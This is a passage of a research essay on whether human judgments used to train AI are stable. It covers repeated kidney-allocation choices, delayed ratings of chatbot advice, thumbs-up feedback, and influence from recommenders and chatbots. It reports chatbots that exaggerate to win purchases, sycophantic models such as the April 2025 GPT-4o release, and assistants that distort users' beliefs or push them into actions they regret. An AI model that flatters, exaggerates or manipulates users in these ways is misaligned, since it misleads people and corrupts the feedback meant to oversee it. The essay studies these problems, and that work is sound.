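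The researchers' conclusion holds when someone only records a person's choices, but it is too strong for an experiment. If Mia took a month off and then went back to weighing four features, fatigue would be the more likely explanation, and a researcher would have learned this from her choices alone.

### What two answers in one session could reveal

The six pairs appeared twice in each session, but the researchers combined all the answers into one score. They could have learned more by measuring disagreement within sessions separately from disagreement between them. Mia's values are unlikely to change during a session of about 22 minutes, and her mood will usually stay much the same. If she answers the same pair differently in that time, it is probably through error or indecision. Any extra disagreement between sessions must have another source.

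Suppose people contradict themselves on 18% of pairs within a session. That is what would happen if each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If their answers on different days also conflict 18% of the time, there is no sign that anything but error is at work. If they conflict 26% of the time, error is not enough. Let c be the share of cases in which the person's underlying view differs between the two days. Their answers will then conflict 82% of the time in those cases, and 18% of the time in the rest:

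0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c = 0.26

This gives c = 0.125, so the view would have differed in one case in eight. Comparing sessions two days apart with sessions a week apart could show whether these differences build up, as lasting changes would, or come and go, as moods would. The three-round formulas treat a mood on the day as error, which this method avoids.

It would still depend on people not remembering their first answer, and on errors within a session being independent. *Temporal variability in moral value judgement* (Surdina and Sanborn, 2017) gives reason to doubt the second condition. Students used a slider to answer the same moral questionnaire six times in 20 to 25 minutes, and the analysis covered 66 of them. The first pass differed from the rest, perhaps because everything in it was new. After that, average scores did not drift.

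But the remaining variation seemed to come from more than one source. When a student's scores on questions about harm rose, their scores on questions about fairness tended to rise too. Scores for loyalty, authority and purity also moved together. Surdina and Sanborn take this as evidence that moral values themselves vary from moment to moment. Some of the pattern may instead come from how students used the slider. They scored harm and fairness high and the rest lower, so a student who used more of the slider's range on one pass would push the two groups of scores apart. Either way, an error that affects several answers at once could make a person look consistent within a session and changeable between sessions.

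### Who is left at the end

Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study, about a third completed three sessions and only 132 completed all five. The people who stayed were probably not typical. If they were more conscientious than those who left, the study underestimates how often people contradict themselves.

Dropout could even make people's rules appear to get simpler over time. If people who weighed many features found the task exhausting and left early, the average rule in later sessions would be simpler even if nobody had simplified their own. Following only the 132 people who finished would remove this problem but leave a small and unusual sample.

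Luttrell and Togans checked whether people's answers to the first survey predicted who would return for the next. In the alcohol study, where 75% returned, nothing they measured predicted who did. In another study, only 54% returned, and people who found the topics personally important were somewhat less likely to return. These checks are useful, but they cannot show whether the people who dropped out had less stable views, because measuring change requires at least two answers from the same person.

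The kidney study could partly address this problem, because even participants who left after one session had seen six pairs twice. If they contradicted themselves in the first session more often than those who stayed, the reported instability is probably too low.

### Remedies that assume the answer

*Moral Change or Noise?* discusses several ways to train AI systems on unstable judgments. A method by Son and colleagues gives recent choices more weight. Methods by Chowdhury and colleagues make training less sensitive to noise, such as mistaken answers.

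Suppose Mia judges one pair of patients in five sessions and chooses A, A, A, B, B. If each answer counts twice as much as the one before, B gets 77% of the total weight and the system learns to prefer B. If the system is instead trained with a robust method that treats her less common answer as noise, it learns to prefer A. Weighting recent answers makes sense if Mia changed her mind, and robust training makes sense if her two choices of B were slips. A developer has to know which happened before choosing a method, but her five answers don't show it.

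Both the weighting and robust training can cause problems when used in the wrong case. If Mia's view never changed, the weighting wastes data, because her five answers reduce random error only about as much as three equally weighted ones would. If she did change her mind, robust training would favor a view she has given up. If she chose B because she was tired, the weighting would give her worst answers the most influence.

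The researchers favour asking people for their reasons, which would often help. "I realised that I was punishing people for being ill" is evidence of a change of mind, and "I stopped reading the list" of fatigue. But asking can alter the judgment. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which some people thought about reasons for their choices, while others responded intuitively or thought about their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons paid more attention to moral norms, such as the rule against killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, adds that this happened however long people spent thinking, and that thinking about reasons had no reliable effect on how much they cared about overall consequences.

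So asking Mia for reasons may move her towards judgments that are easy to defend with a rule, as well as uncover why she chose as she did. People who think considered judgments are the ones made with reasons in mind will welcome this, while those who think moral intuitions can be sound even when people cannot explain them will see it as a distortion. Like the other remedies, asking for reasons depends on a view about which judgments count.

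### Separating fatigue from reflection

An experiment could vary fatigue and reflection independently. Researchers could randomly assign people to sessions of 15 or 60 pairs and repeat a few pairs within every session. Between sessions, half of each group could read arguments against their earlier judgments, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest as a more direct test of whether reasons change people's minds. A "too close to call" button would separate indifference from error. Everyone would return after a month's rest.

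If rules became simpler only in the long sessions and grew complex again after the break, fatigue would be the best explanation. If they also became simpler in the short sessions and stayed that way, people had more likely settled on what mattered to them. If the arguments produced lasting changes, then reasons can influence these judgments, even if they seldom do in an ordinary week.

At the end, researchers could show each person the choices on which their early and late rules disagree, and ask which they stand by. Only half the people should get this question before a final set of choices, so that researchers can see whether asking changes the answers. The results would describe causes within groups much better than the cause in Mia's case. A developer might know only that people with answers like hers had usually grown tired, which would be a reason to ask her before using either rule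 to allocate a kidney.

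## Are later ratings of AI answers better guides than immediate ones?

The patients in the kidney study were imaginary, so participants learned nothing between sessions about how their choices had turned out. People who ask a chatbot for advice often do learn how their choices turned out. If Ana resigns because an AI assistant encouraged her to, she will know a month later whether she has found another job and may rate the advice differently.

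Her later score would be better informed, but that alone would not make it more considered. She might receive a rejection letter and mark the advice down in anger, without thinking about it further. Or she might spend the month going over the same facts and reach a more thoughtful view without learning anything new.

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as health, careers and relationships, and reported following its advice. Many users should therefore have outcomes by which to judge the advice they received.

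### Two ratings, two days apart

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE to collect both kinds of rating during everyday chatbot use. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts the user's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by topic. The extension tracks nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework.
2. If a conversation fits one of them, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness.
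3. The extension then watches for an email in Gmail that is on the same topic and uses many of the same words. After a conversation about a holiday, this might be a booking confirmation.
4. When it finds one, it shows the user the original question and answer. It asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.
5. It also asks permission to send the researchers the user's browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email. Without permission, the history stays on the user's computer.

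The email is only a hint that something has happened. It does not show that the user followed the advice or that the advice caused the outcome.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and people rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Their ratings changed as follows:

| | Rose | Fell | Stayed the same | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
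| Relevance | 18 | 36 | 17 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 31 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | 48 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 42 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 56 | .083 |

The p-value is the probability of a shift at least this one-sided if ratings were equally likely to rise or fall. Researchers usually look for a value below .05, and only the shift in trust ratings met that standard.

In interviews, participants mostly explained their changes by what had happened since the conversation, such as trying out an answer or checking it elsewhere. One had followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and found the meal disappointing. (She had not rated that conversation through BITE, but it shows how an answer can look clear until someone uses it.)

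Another participant, a teaching assistant, discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several academic papers, and then raised his ratings of the answer's relevance and accuracy. He explained that "with more time to sit with it" he had been able to reflect, but he had also gathered information, so we can't tell whether time, reflection, or the new information changed his mind.

### How much eight people can show

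The figures for clarity look odd. If 29 independent ratings were equally likely to rise or fall, they would all move in the same direction only about once in 268 million times, yet the p-value is .068. The Wilcoxon test, which the researchers used, gives almost exactly this value for just four numbers that all fell. For three equal rises, it gives .083, which is the p-value for harmfulness.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers combined each person's ratings before running the test. That would be sensible, because 20 low scores from one sceptical person are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. But it would also mean that the clarity result comes from about four people and the trust result from at most eight.

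Running five tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value below .05 about 23% of the time. All five averages became less favorable to the chatbot, which is harder to attribute to chance. But someone who now likes an answer less may rate it worse on every scale, so these are not five separate findings.

Asking people on the second screen whether they would rate the answer differently may also have caused some of the changes. An invitation to reconsider does not always have much effect, since the students in the experiment by Benjamin and colleagues rarely changed answers that already agreed. But people may click the most favorable score in a pop-up just to dismiss it, then take more care when later asked to reconsider. Their clarity scores could then only fall and their harmfulness scores could only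 rise, even if they had learned nothing. A comparison group who re-rated answers at random times, without a related email, would have shown how often ratings change just because people are asked again.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. The study gives good examples of why people revise their ratings, but only weak evidence about how often or in which direction they do.

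### New information without a long wait

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues gave people new information within a single session, which largely removes the effect of time. Satisfaction with one chatbot fell sharply once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers also tested a second chatbot that they had trained to do well on this kind of later, better-informed rating.

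Collecting such ratings from real customers would be slow, and some customers would have to make bad purchases, so the researchers simulated the process. A language model played a customer who talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. The model then simulated the outcome, such as whether the television had an 8K screen, and judged the chatbot's service in light of that outcome. The training used no human ratings.

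An example shows why the timing of the rating matters. Suppose a television has a 10% chance of meeting Ben's requirement. Buying it is worth 1 to him if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. A chatbot that exaggerates might convince him the chance is 90%. He would then expect a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and would probably rate the chatbot highly. An honest chatbot would talk him out of buying, leaving him with a benefit of 0.

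If Ben rates the chatbots after a simulated outcome, exaggerating no longer helps a chatbot's rating. The purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the honest chatbot does better. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate, but the chatbot's claims to Ben must not be able to influence it. If it wrongly put the chance at 30%, the purchase would be worth −0.4, which is still worse than nothing.

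The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The regret rate reflects how often buyers chose to return the item. The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

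The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one was far more useful. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, initial satisfaction was not clearly related to how well they had done. These results are much stronger evidence than the BITE study that immediate ratings can miss something important.

It is evidence about one kind of mistake, though. The researchers told people what to look for, and the product either had that feature or did not. Once buyers knew which, they hardly needed to reflect. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may have to work out what she wants as well as what will happen, and a simulated outcome would help her only with what will happen.

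### More time to think

In 2018, before chatbots were in wide use, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Oxford and the research organisation Ought studied the effect of thinking time in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They wanted to predict what people would conclude after careful thought, since such judgments are slow to collect. A student might need five hours to check a video lecture for errors, but only 30 seconds to form an impression of it. If a computer could learn when first impressions hold up, it could predict careful judgments from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

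The researchers asked people how likely various statements were to be true. Some statements called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. People had 15 seconds to answer, another minute to revise, and three more minutes to revise again. They could not look anything up, so they could improve their answers only by thinking. Other statements came from American politicians and commentators. For these, people had periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could search the web, so their revisions could reflect new information as well as further thought.

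More than 800 people made over 25,000 judgments. Their slow answers were more accurate than their fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People often began with answers near 50% and grew more confident in one direction or the other. When they were confident from the start, they were less likely to change their minds.

The researchers then tried to predict the slow answers, measuring each method by its average squared error. For the estimation questions, always guessing 50% gave an error of 0.138, and the best method reduced this to 0.098. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow judgments from the training data, the lowest error was 0.112, so the quick judgments preserved about two-thirds of the improvement. Slow judgments about politicians' statements were harder to predict. Even with all the training data, the lowest error was 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always guessing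 50%.

This approach could not yet predict one person's considered view. On both tasks, the method that did best with the full data pooled everyone's judgments of the same question, regardless of who gave them. Evans and colleagues could not distinguish real differences between people from noise, partly because most people had answered only a few questions. They concluded that their data were a poor test of the idea and recommended tasks where longer thought helps. They also tried asking researchers how useful they found particular papers, a judgment closer to a preference, but too few volunteers took part.

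A short pause can change a judgment even when people have nothing to look up or calculate. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes research in which people had to wait before judging whether someone had broken a rule. The delay made them stick more closely to the rule's wording. One explanation is that it gave them time to hold back an immediate moral reaction. If so, a longer wait would make little further difference. The slower judgment is the more considered one only if that moral reaction was a mistake rather than a good reason to depart from the wording.

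### What thumbs-up ratings miss

Before OpenAI released a flattering version of its model in April 2025, it gave the version to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, four days after the release. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller, more cautious account on 2 May, OpenAI blamed the combined effect of its changes, which it thought had weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

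Neither account reports what the test users thought a week later. Their immediate approval did not reveal a fault that some experts had sensed, but the episode does not show that the users would have noticed it given time.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's AI model Claude might have led people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that did not reflect their values, or to actions they would not stand by. They used other Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

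The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, and then written things like "it wasn't me".

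To compare these signs with ratings, the researchers classified over 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values, or made a moral judgment that was not their own | Well below average |

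These ratings don't show that people approve at first and regret it later, because each conversation has only one rating and the groups contain different people. The low ratings in the last row are also partly a result of how that group was defined. Regret was one of the signs used to put a conversation in it, and someone who has just told a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

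Waiting improves a rating only if the person learns something or reconsiders in the meantime. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs and gave high ratings still held those beliefs when the conversation ended, so many would probably have approved just as strongly two days later.

The study probably underestimates regret, because it could detect only regret that people expressed in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell Claude. A bias in thumbs-up ratings also does not automatically carry over into a trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts human preferences, which Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to choose among up to 32 candidate answers, the rate of harmful deference did not change much.

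*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives developers a reason for caution about using an AI judge instead of waiting for users' later ratings. In the study, language models revised answers with or without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions based on feedback fixed more of the problems in question, but in most settings an AI judge comparing the two versions side by side preferred the one made without it. The judge may have failed to detect what mattered to the user, or the revisions based on feedback may have fixed one fault and introduced others.

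Researchers can also specify a person's considered goal in advance. For *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) created 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. In one, a person hopes to avoid injury but is drawn to extreme workouts. Such scenarios can test whether a model supports the stated goal. With a real user, the developer would first have to find out which of the two wishes the person stands by.

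### Separating time, information and reflection

An experiment could vary these three causes independently. Several hundred people would ask a chatbot which of several fictional phone contracts suited them, and rate its advice. Because the contracts are fictional, nobody could look them up between ratings. The researcher would then randomly decide three things for each person:

- whether they re-rate the advice after ten minutes or after two days
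- whether they first see an accurate check of the chatbot's claims
- whether they first spend five minutes writing about the advice or doing an unrelated puzzle

This produces eight groups. The group that re-rates after ten minutes, with no check and only the puzzle, would show how much people change their ratings just because they are asked again. Suppose trust falls by 0.1 points in that group, by 0.6 among those who also see the check, and by 0.2 among those who write instead of doing the puzzle. If the two effects added up, people who both saw the check and wrote would lower their ratings by 0.7. If their ratings fell by 1.1, thinking would have helped them use the information. If two days alone made no difference, the delay in a study like BITE would matter only because of what people do during it.

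The checks would have to support the chatbot's answers as often as they contradicted them, or people might learn to lower their ratings whenever a check appeared. At the end, everyone would say which of their ratings they stood by, as in the snack and kidney experiments proposed earlier. Some people might prefer their first rating even after learning more, for example because they had wanted a quick suggestion and still thought the one they got was good.

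### Hindsight, luck and faded memories

Knowing the outcome can also make ratings worse. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If Ana's new employer goes bankrupt, she may feel that the assistant should have warned her, even if nobody could have known. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell hindsight bias from better judgment in their data. Hindsight bias is less of a concern in the shopping experiment, because the chatbot had the product details and could have told the truth.

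The regretted messages in Claude conversations are harder to interpret because many had led to arguments, rejection or blocked numbers. Some people said they regretted the message instantly, which suggests that it never felt like theirs. Others might have been happy with the same words if the reply had been warm.

A more precise question would help, because "How did it turn out?" and "Was it good advice, given what you had told the chatbot?" can have different answers, and a single score mixes them.

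Luck matters less when developers pool many people's ratings. Suppose good advice works out for 70% of users and poor advice for 50%, and users give a 5 if the advice works and a 1 if it doesn't. Over thousands of users, the good advice will average about 3.8 and the poor advice about 3.0. But if only one person rates each, the good advice will score lower 15% of the time and tie half the time. Ana makes her decision once, so her later score may reflect her luck more than the quality of the advice.

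Pooling ratings does not solve the problem of rare harm. If a chatbot tells 200 people to skip insurance and one of them loses a house, the other 199 may be pleased with the money they saved. If they all rate the advice 5 out of 5 and the person who lost the house rates it 1, the average is still 4.98. People who have been badly hurt may also be the least likely to return to rate the advice.

Forgetting is an easier problem to deal with. BITE showed people the original exchange, and some participants said their browsing history helped them remember what they had been thinking. But one participant found it hard to reflect on a long discussion in which no single answer had led to the decision.

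It is also unclear how long to wait. The estate agent needed only two days to learn that a workplace policy no longer existed, but Ana would learn very little about leaving her job in that time. She might score the advice 20 after three months without work, and 90 after five years in a job she loves. By then, the developer would have long since replaced the model that gave the advice.

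## Do AI systems change the judgments they record?

Ana will probably keep using the AI assistant between her first and second scores for its advice. If her opinion changes in that time, the assistant may have helped change it. A change that would have happened without the assistant is a natural shift, and one that the assistant caused is an induced shift.

A system can change people's judgments by showing them a prediction of what they will think, selecting what they see, persuading them in conversation, or agreeing with whatever they say. The oldest evidence is for predictions, which film websites displayed long before chatbots could argue with people.

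### Showing people a prediction

*Is seeing believing?* (2003), by Dan Cosley and colleagues, describes an experiment in which members of a film website re-rated films while looking at predictions of their ratings. The researchers had deliberately made some predictions too high or too low. Members' new ratings moved towards the predictions, including the false ones. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors* that people who saw no predictions re-rated the films very consistently.

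*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined consistency over longer periods, using more recent data from the film website MovieLens. In 1,444 cases, a member had rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical 49% of the time and had a correlation of 0.86. Such inconsistency can hide a small shift in ratings, but it would not pull them towards a false prediction.

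Cosley's participants judged films from memory, so they may have used the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments that largely removed this possibility by having people rate something immediately after watching or reading it.

In the first experiment, people rated 105 television shows and then watched the same episode of one show. Some saw a made-up prediction that they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, others saw a prediction of 1.5, and a control group saw none. The low prediction reduced people's ratings, but the high one did not clearly raise them. Neither had a clear effect when the researchers presented the prediction system as unreliable. People therefore seem to have treated the prediction partly as advice, unlike the social security numbers in the experiment by Ariely and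 colleagues.

It made no clear difference whether people saw the prediction before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterward cannot change how much someone enjoyed watching, so at least some of the effect was probably on how people turned their experience into a score. They may also have remembered the episode differently.

The second experiment used a real recommender system's predictions, either unaltered or raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. Unaltered predictions had no effect compared with showing no prediction. In the third, each person rated 50 jokes and then read others alongside predictions distorted by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Adomavicius and colleagues report that ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of distortion. With the largest distortions, people rated jokes about half a star above or below the system's real prediction.

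Nobody could spot a shift of 0.35 stars in one person's record, because people who rate a film twice without interference typically give ratings more than half a star apart. But while pooling thousands of ratings would remove ordinary errors, it would not remove a shift towards inflated predictions.

Suppose Mia would always give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but a website shows her a prediction of 4. If the prediction affects her rating as predictions did in the joke experiment, she will give the film 3.35 stars. The prediction will appear to be off by 0.65 stars, when it was really off by a whole star. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) uses the term "preference pollution" for this kind of unintended link between a system's recommendations and people's later ratings. It affects the data that developers use to train a system and to measure its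 accuracy.

If the website then uses Mia's latest rating as its next prediction, the mistake will fade. She will see 3.35 and give the film 3.12, then see 3.12 and give it 3.04. But if the website always predicts one star more than her last rating, perhaps to encourage her to watch more, the inflation will last. Her ratings will rise from 3.35 to 3.47 and 3.51, and settle at about 3.54. They would look much the same if she had gradually come to like the film a little more and then made up her mind.

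*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, a later paper, reports three experiments in which randomly assigned recommendations also changed how much people offered to pay for digital songs, even after the researchers accounted for their tastes. In *To Switch or Not To Switch* (2011), people chose between the same pairs of items twice, and seeing what others preferred swayed their second choices. Ana's app could have affected her scores in the same way when it began to show other users' average.

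A prediction seems to influence people less when it is not on the screen. MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen and colleagues compared 26,020 of these answers with the site's predictions, which members could have seen elsewhere on the site. The answers matched the predictions, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, and nearly half differed by a star or more. The match rate was 13.1% when the researchers instead compared each answer with the prediction for another film the same member had been asked about. This suggests that members rarely copied the site's numbers, though the test was not randomised.

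### Selecting what people see

A recommender system can influence people's ratings without showing them any number, because people can only rate what they have come across. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens with more than 1,000 users over six months. They randomly divided the 750 films that the system ranked highest for each user into three groups. The system could recommend films from the first group. Films in the second appeared only in surveys that asked what the user expected to think of them, and films in the third, the control group, were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

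Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Including a film in a survey raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, and making it eligible for recommendation raised it by 1.8. The three groups contained equally promising films for each user, so the difference cannot be due to the system picking films they would have watched anyway.

Recommendations also changed what people expected. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them less unsure and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Users with a firm expectation changed it much less. The researchers think they may have underestimated the effect, because they could ask again only about films that users had not watched, so the comparison left out users whom a recommendation persuaded to watch a film straight away.

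Part of this effect was ordinary learning. Recommendations made users more likely to open a film's page and read about it, and expectations changed more among users who did. Someone who reads that a film is by a director she loves has a good reason to expect more of it. A shift caused by a recommendation can therefore be a real change of mind, and we cannot tell from its cause whether the new preference is considered.

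Selecting what people see mainly affects which things they rate. Suppose Ben enjoys comedies and documentaries equally, but an app shows him 50 comedies for each documentary. After a year he has rated 200 comedies and 4 documentaries. Every rating may be honest and unchanged by the app's selection, but a developer who looked at what he watches would conclude that he strongly prefers comedies. His average ratings for the two kinds of film would be fairer evidence, though an average of four ratings is not very precise.

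People's own choices add to the problem. Chen and colleagues found that members went on to rate 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, and only 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. Ratings therefore contain little information about things people avoid, and a system that learns from them may never get evidence that someone's dislike was mistaken.

Selection might also change Ben's tastes over time. Aridor and colleagues found signs that watching one film teaches people about similar films. If Ben is surer of what to expect from a comedy than from a documentary, he may choose the comedy even when the app offers both. He may also come to like comedies more because he keeps choosing them.

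News raises the same concern about political opinions. Recommender systems can show people articles that reinforce what they already believe, often without their noticing (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026, *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*). Large experiments have found little or no effect on attitudes. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. This greatly changed what people saw, but the researchers found no significant change in how politically polarised they were.

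In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a more targeted experiment with 1,256 users of X. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts hostile to political opponents up or down in users' feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Even three months of a different feed may be too short to undo the effects of years of the usual one, so neither experiment rules out larger long-term effects.

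### Persuading people in conversation

Unlike a feed or a star rating, a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and their reasons for believing it. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4 that tried to talk them out of it, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the model. The persuasive conversations reduced people's belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

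Other opinions have been harder to move. In a 2025 study, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points, perhaps because voters there had heard fewer of the arguments.

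Effects can also wear off. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When they contacted some of these people a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Suppose Ana rates a policy at 50, talks to a chatbot and rates it at 60, then rates it at 54 a month later. Most of the change has gone, so a researcher who had only her scores might take the 60 for an error or a passing mood. If her rating had stayed at 60, as the conspiracy believers' opinions stayed lower, it would look like a lasting change of mind. In both cases, a researcher who also had a dated log of her chats could see that her opinion moved just after one of them. That would be reason to suspect the chatbot, though she might have started the conversation because she was already having doubts.

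Whether such a change is an improvement depends partly on whether the chatbot's claims were true. A fact-checker found that nearly all of a sample of the chatbot's claims in the conspiracy conversations were true, so many of those people probably changed their minds for good reasons. But in the British study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The size and duration of a shift are therefore poor guides to whether it was well founded.

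An AI system can change people's opinions without openly arguing for a view. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and others wrote without one. People who had used the assistant tended to argue for the side it favoured, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. A record of their judgments over time would be especially misleading, because their own writing would seem to confirm the opinions they reported.

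There is less experimental evidence about attachment to chatbots. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so those who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show how people would have felt without one.

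### Agreeing with people

A chatbot that agrees with someone may not change their opinion at all. It may instead stop them from changing it themselves.

Suppose Mia quarrels with a friend and, still angry, rates how right she was at 90 out of 100. Left to herself, she would calm down, remember what she had said, and give 50 a week later. Instead, she talks about the quarrel every evening with a chatbot that takes her side, and she gives 88 after one week and 91 after two. Her passing view now looks like a considered one, because her answers stay close to their average of about 90 and she would tell a researcher who asked that she stood by them.

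This influence is hard to detect because researchers usually look for changes that need explaining, and Mia's record contains none. The chatbot prevented a natural drop to 50, but researchers cannot tell that from her scores alone. A log of her conversations would help less than it would with persuasion, because her scores contain no jump to connect with a conversation.

Averages across many users could also hide the effect. Suppose half the users of a chatbot rate a policy at 40 and the other half at 60. If the chatbot reinforces what each user already thinks, the two groups might move to 30 and 70, but the average would still be 50. The average would move if the chatbot instead persuaded everyone towards one side.

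Kelley and Riedl cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggesting that flattering, uncritical answers lead people to judge their own behaviour as more morally right and make them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Participants also rated the agreeable answers as better, so training a model on their ratings could encourage flattery, as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks probably did.

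Those experiments measured people's views soon after the conversation, so they do not show whether an angry person would still feel they were in the right weeks later. Mia's case is a plausible extension of the results, but testing it would require repeated ratings from people with and without an agreeable chatbot.

Chatbots may become more agreeable as they learn about a user. Kelley and Riedl tested this by comparing nine language models' answers with and without a short description of an imaginary user, including age, education and personality. Another model judged the differences. The questions included 250 requests for personal advice from Reddit and 250 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users said they had.

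With a description, the models gave more emotional support and hedged more in both sets, but they were no less likely to hold the second group responsible. When giving personal advice, they were also more likely to question how the user had described the problem. Knowing more about Mia might therefore lead a chatbot to be kinder to her while still telling her that her friend had a point.

In debates, however, models that had a description of the user became more open to the user's side. In simulated ten-round arguments, one model defended a position while a second copy of it kept objecting. The defender gave up its position more often when the objections drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience than when they were generic. If real users' personal details have the same effect, a chatbot could start by disagreeing with Mia and end up agreeing with her after she had told it enough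 about her life. She might then reasonably, but wrongly, think her view had survived a serious challenge.

These tests were run on models, not people. They show that the conditions for Mia's mistake exist, but not how often anyone makes it.

### How being surveyed changes people

Repeated surveys can also change people's judgments. In the BITE study, they led one participant to trust the chatbot's praise less.

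The MovieLens experiment is a rare measurement of how questions alone affect behavior. Aridor and colleagues found that merely including a film in their surveys made users about a sixth more likely to watch it. Asking Ben what he expects of a documentary could have a similar effect, because the question reminds him that the documentary exists.

Asking could also affect the rating he gives later. If he says he expects to give the documentary four stars, he may give it four partly to be consistent. Chen and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because members' expectations were surprisingly accurate. In 551 cases, a member rated a film at least a day after saying what they expected to think of it. Their expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions.

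The researchers checked whether members were just repeating themselves by looking at 238 films that members had rated at least a month earlier, and often years earlier, but now said they had not seen. Members' expectations for these films correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings. An expectation cannot influence a rating already given, so people evidently know something about their own tastes. However, they may have half-remembered some of the films, and recommender systems did about as well as people on these films.

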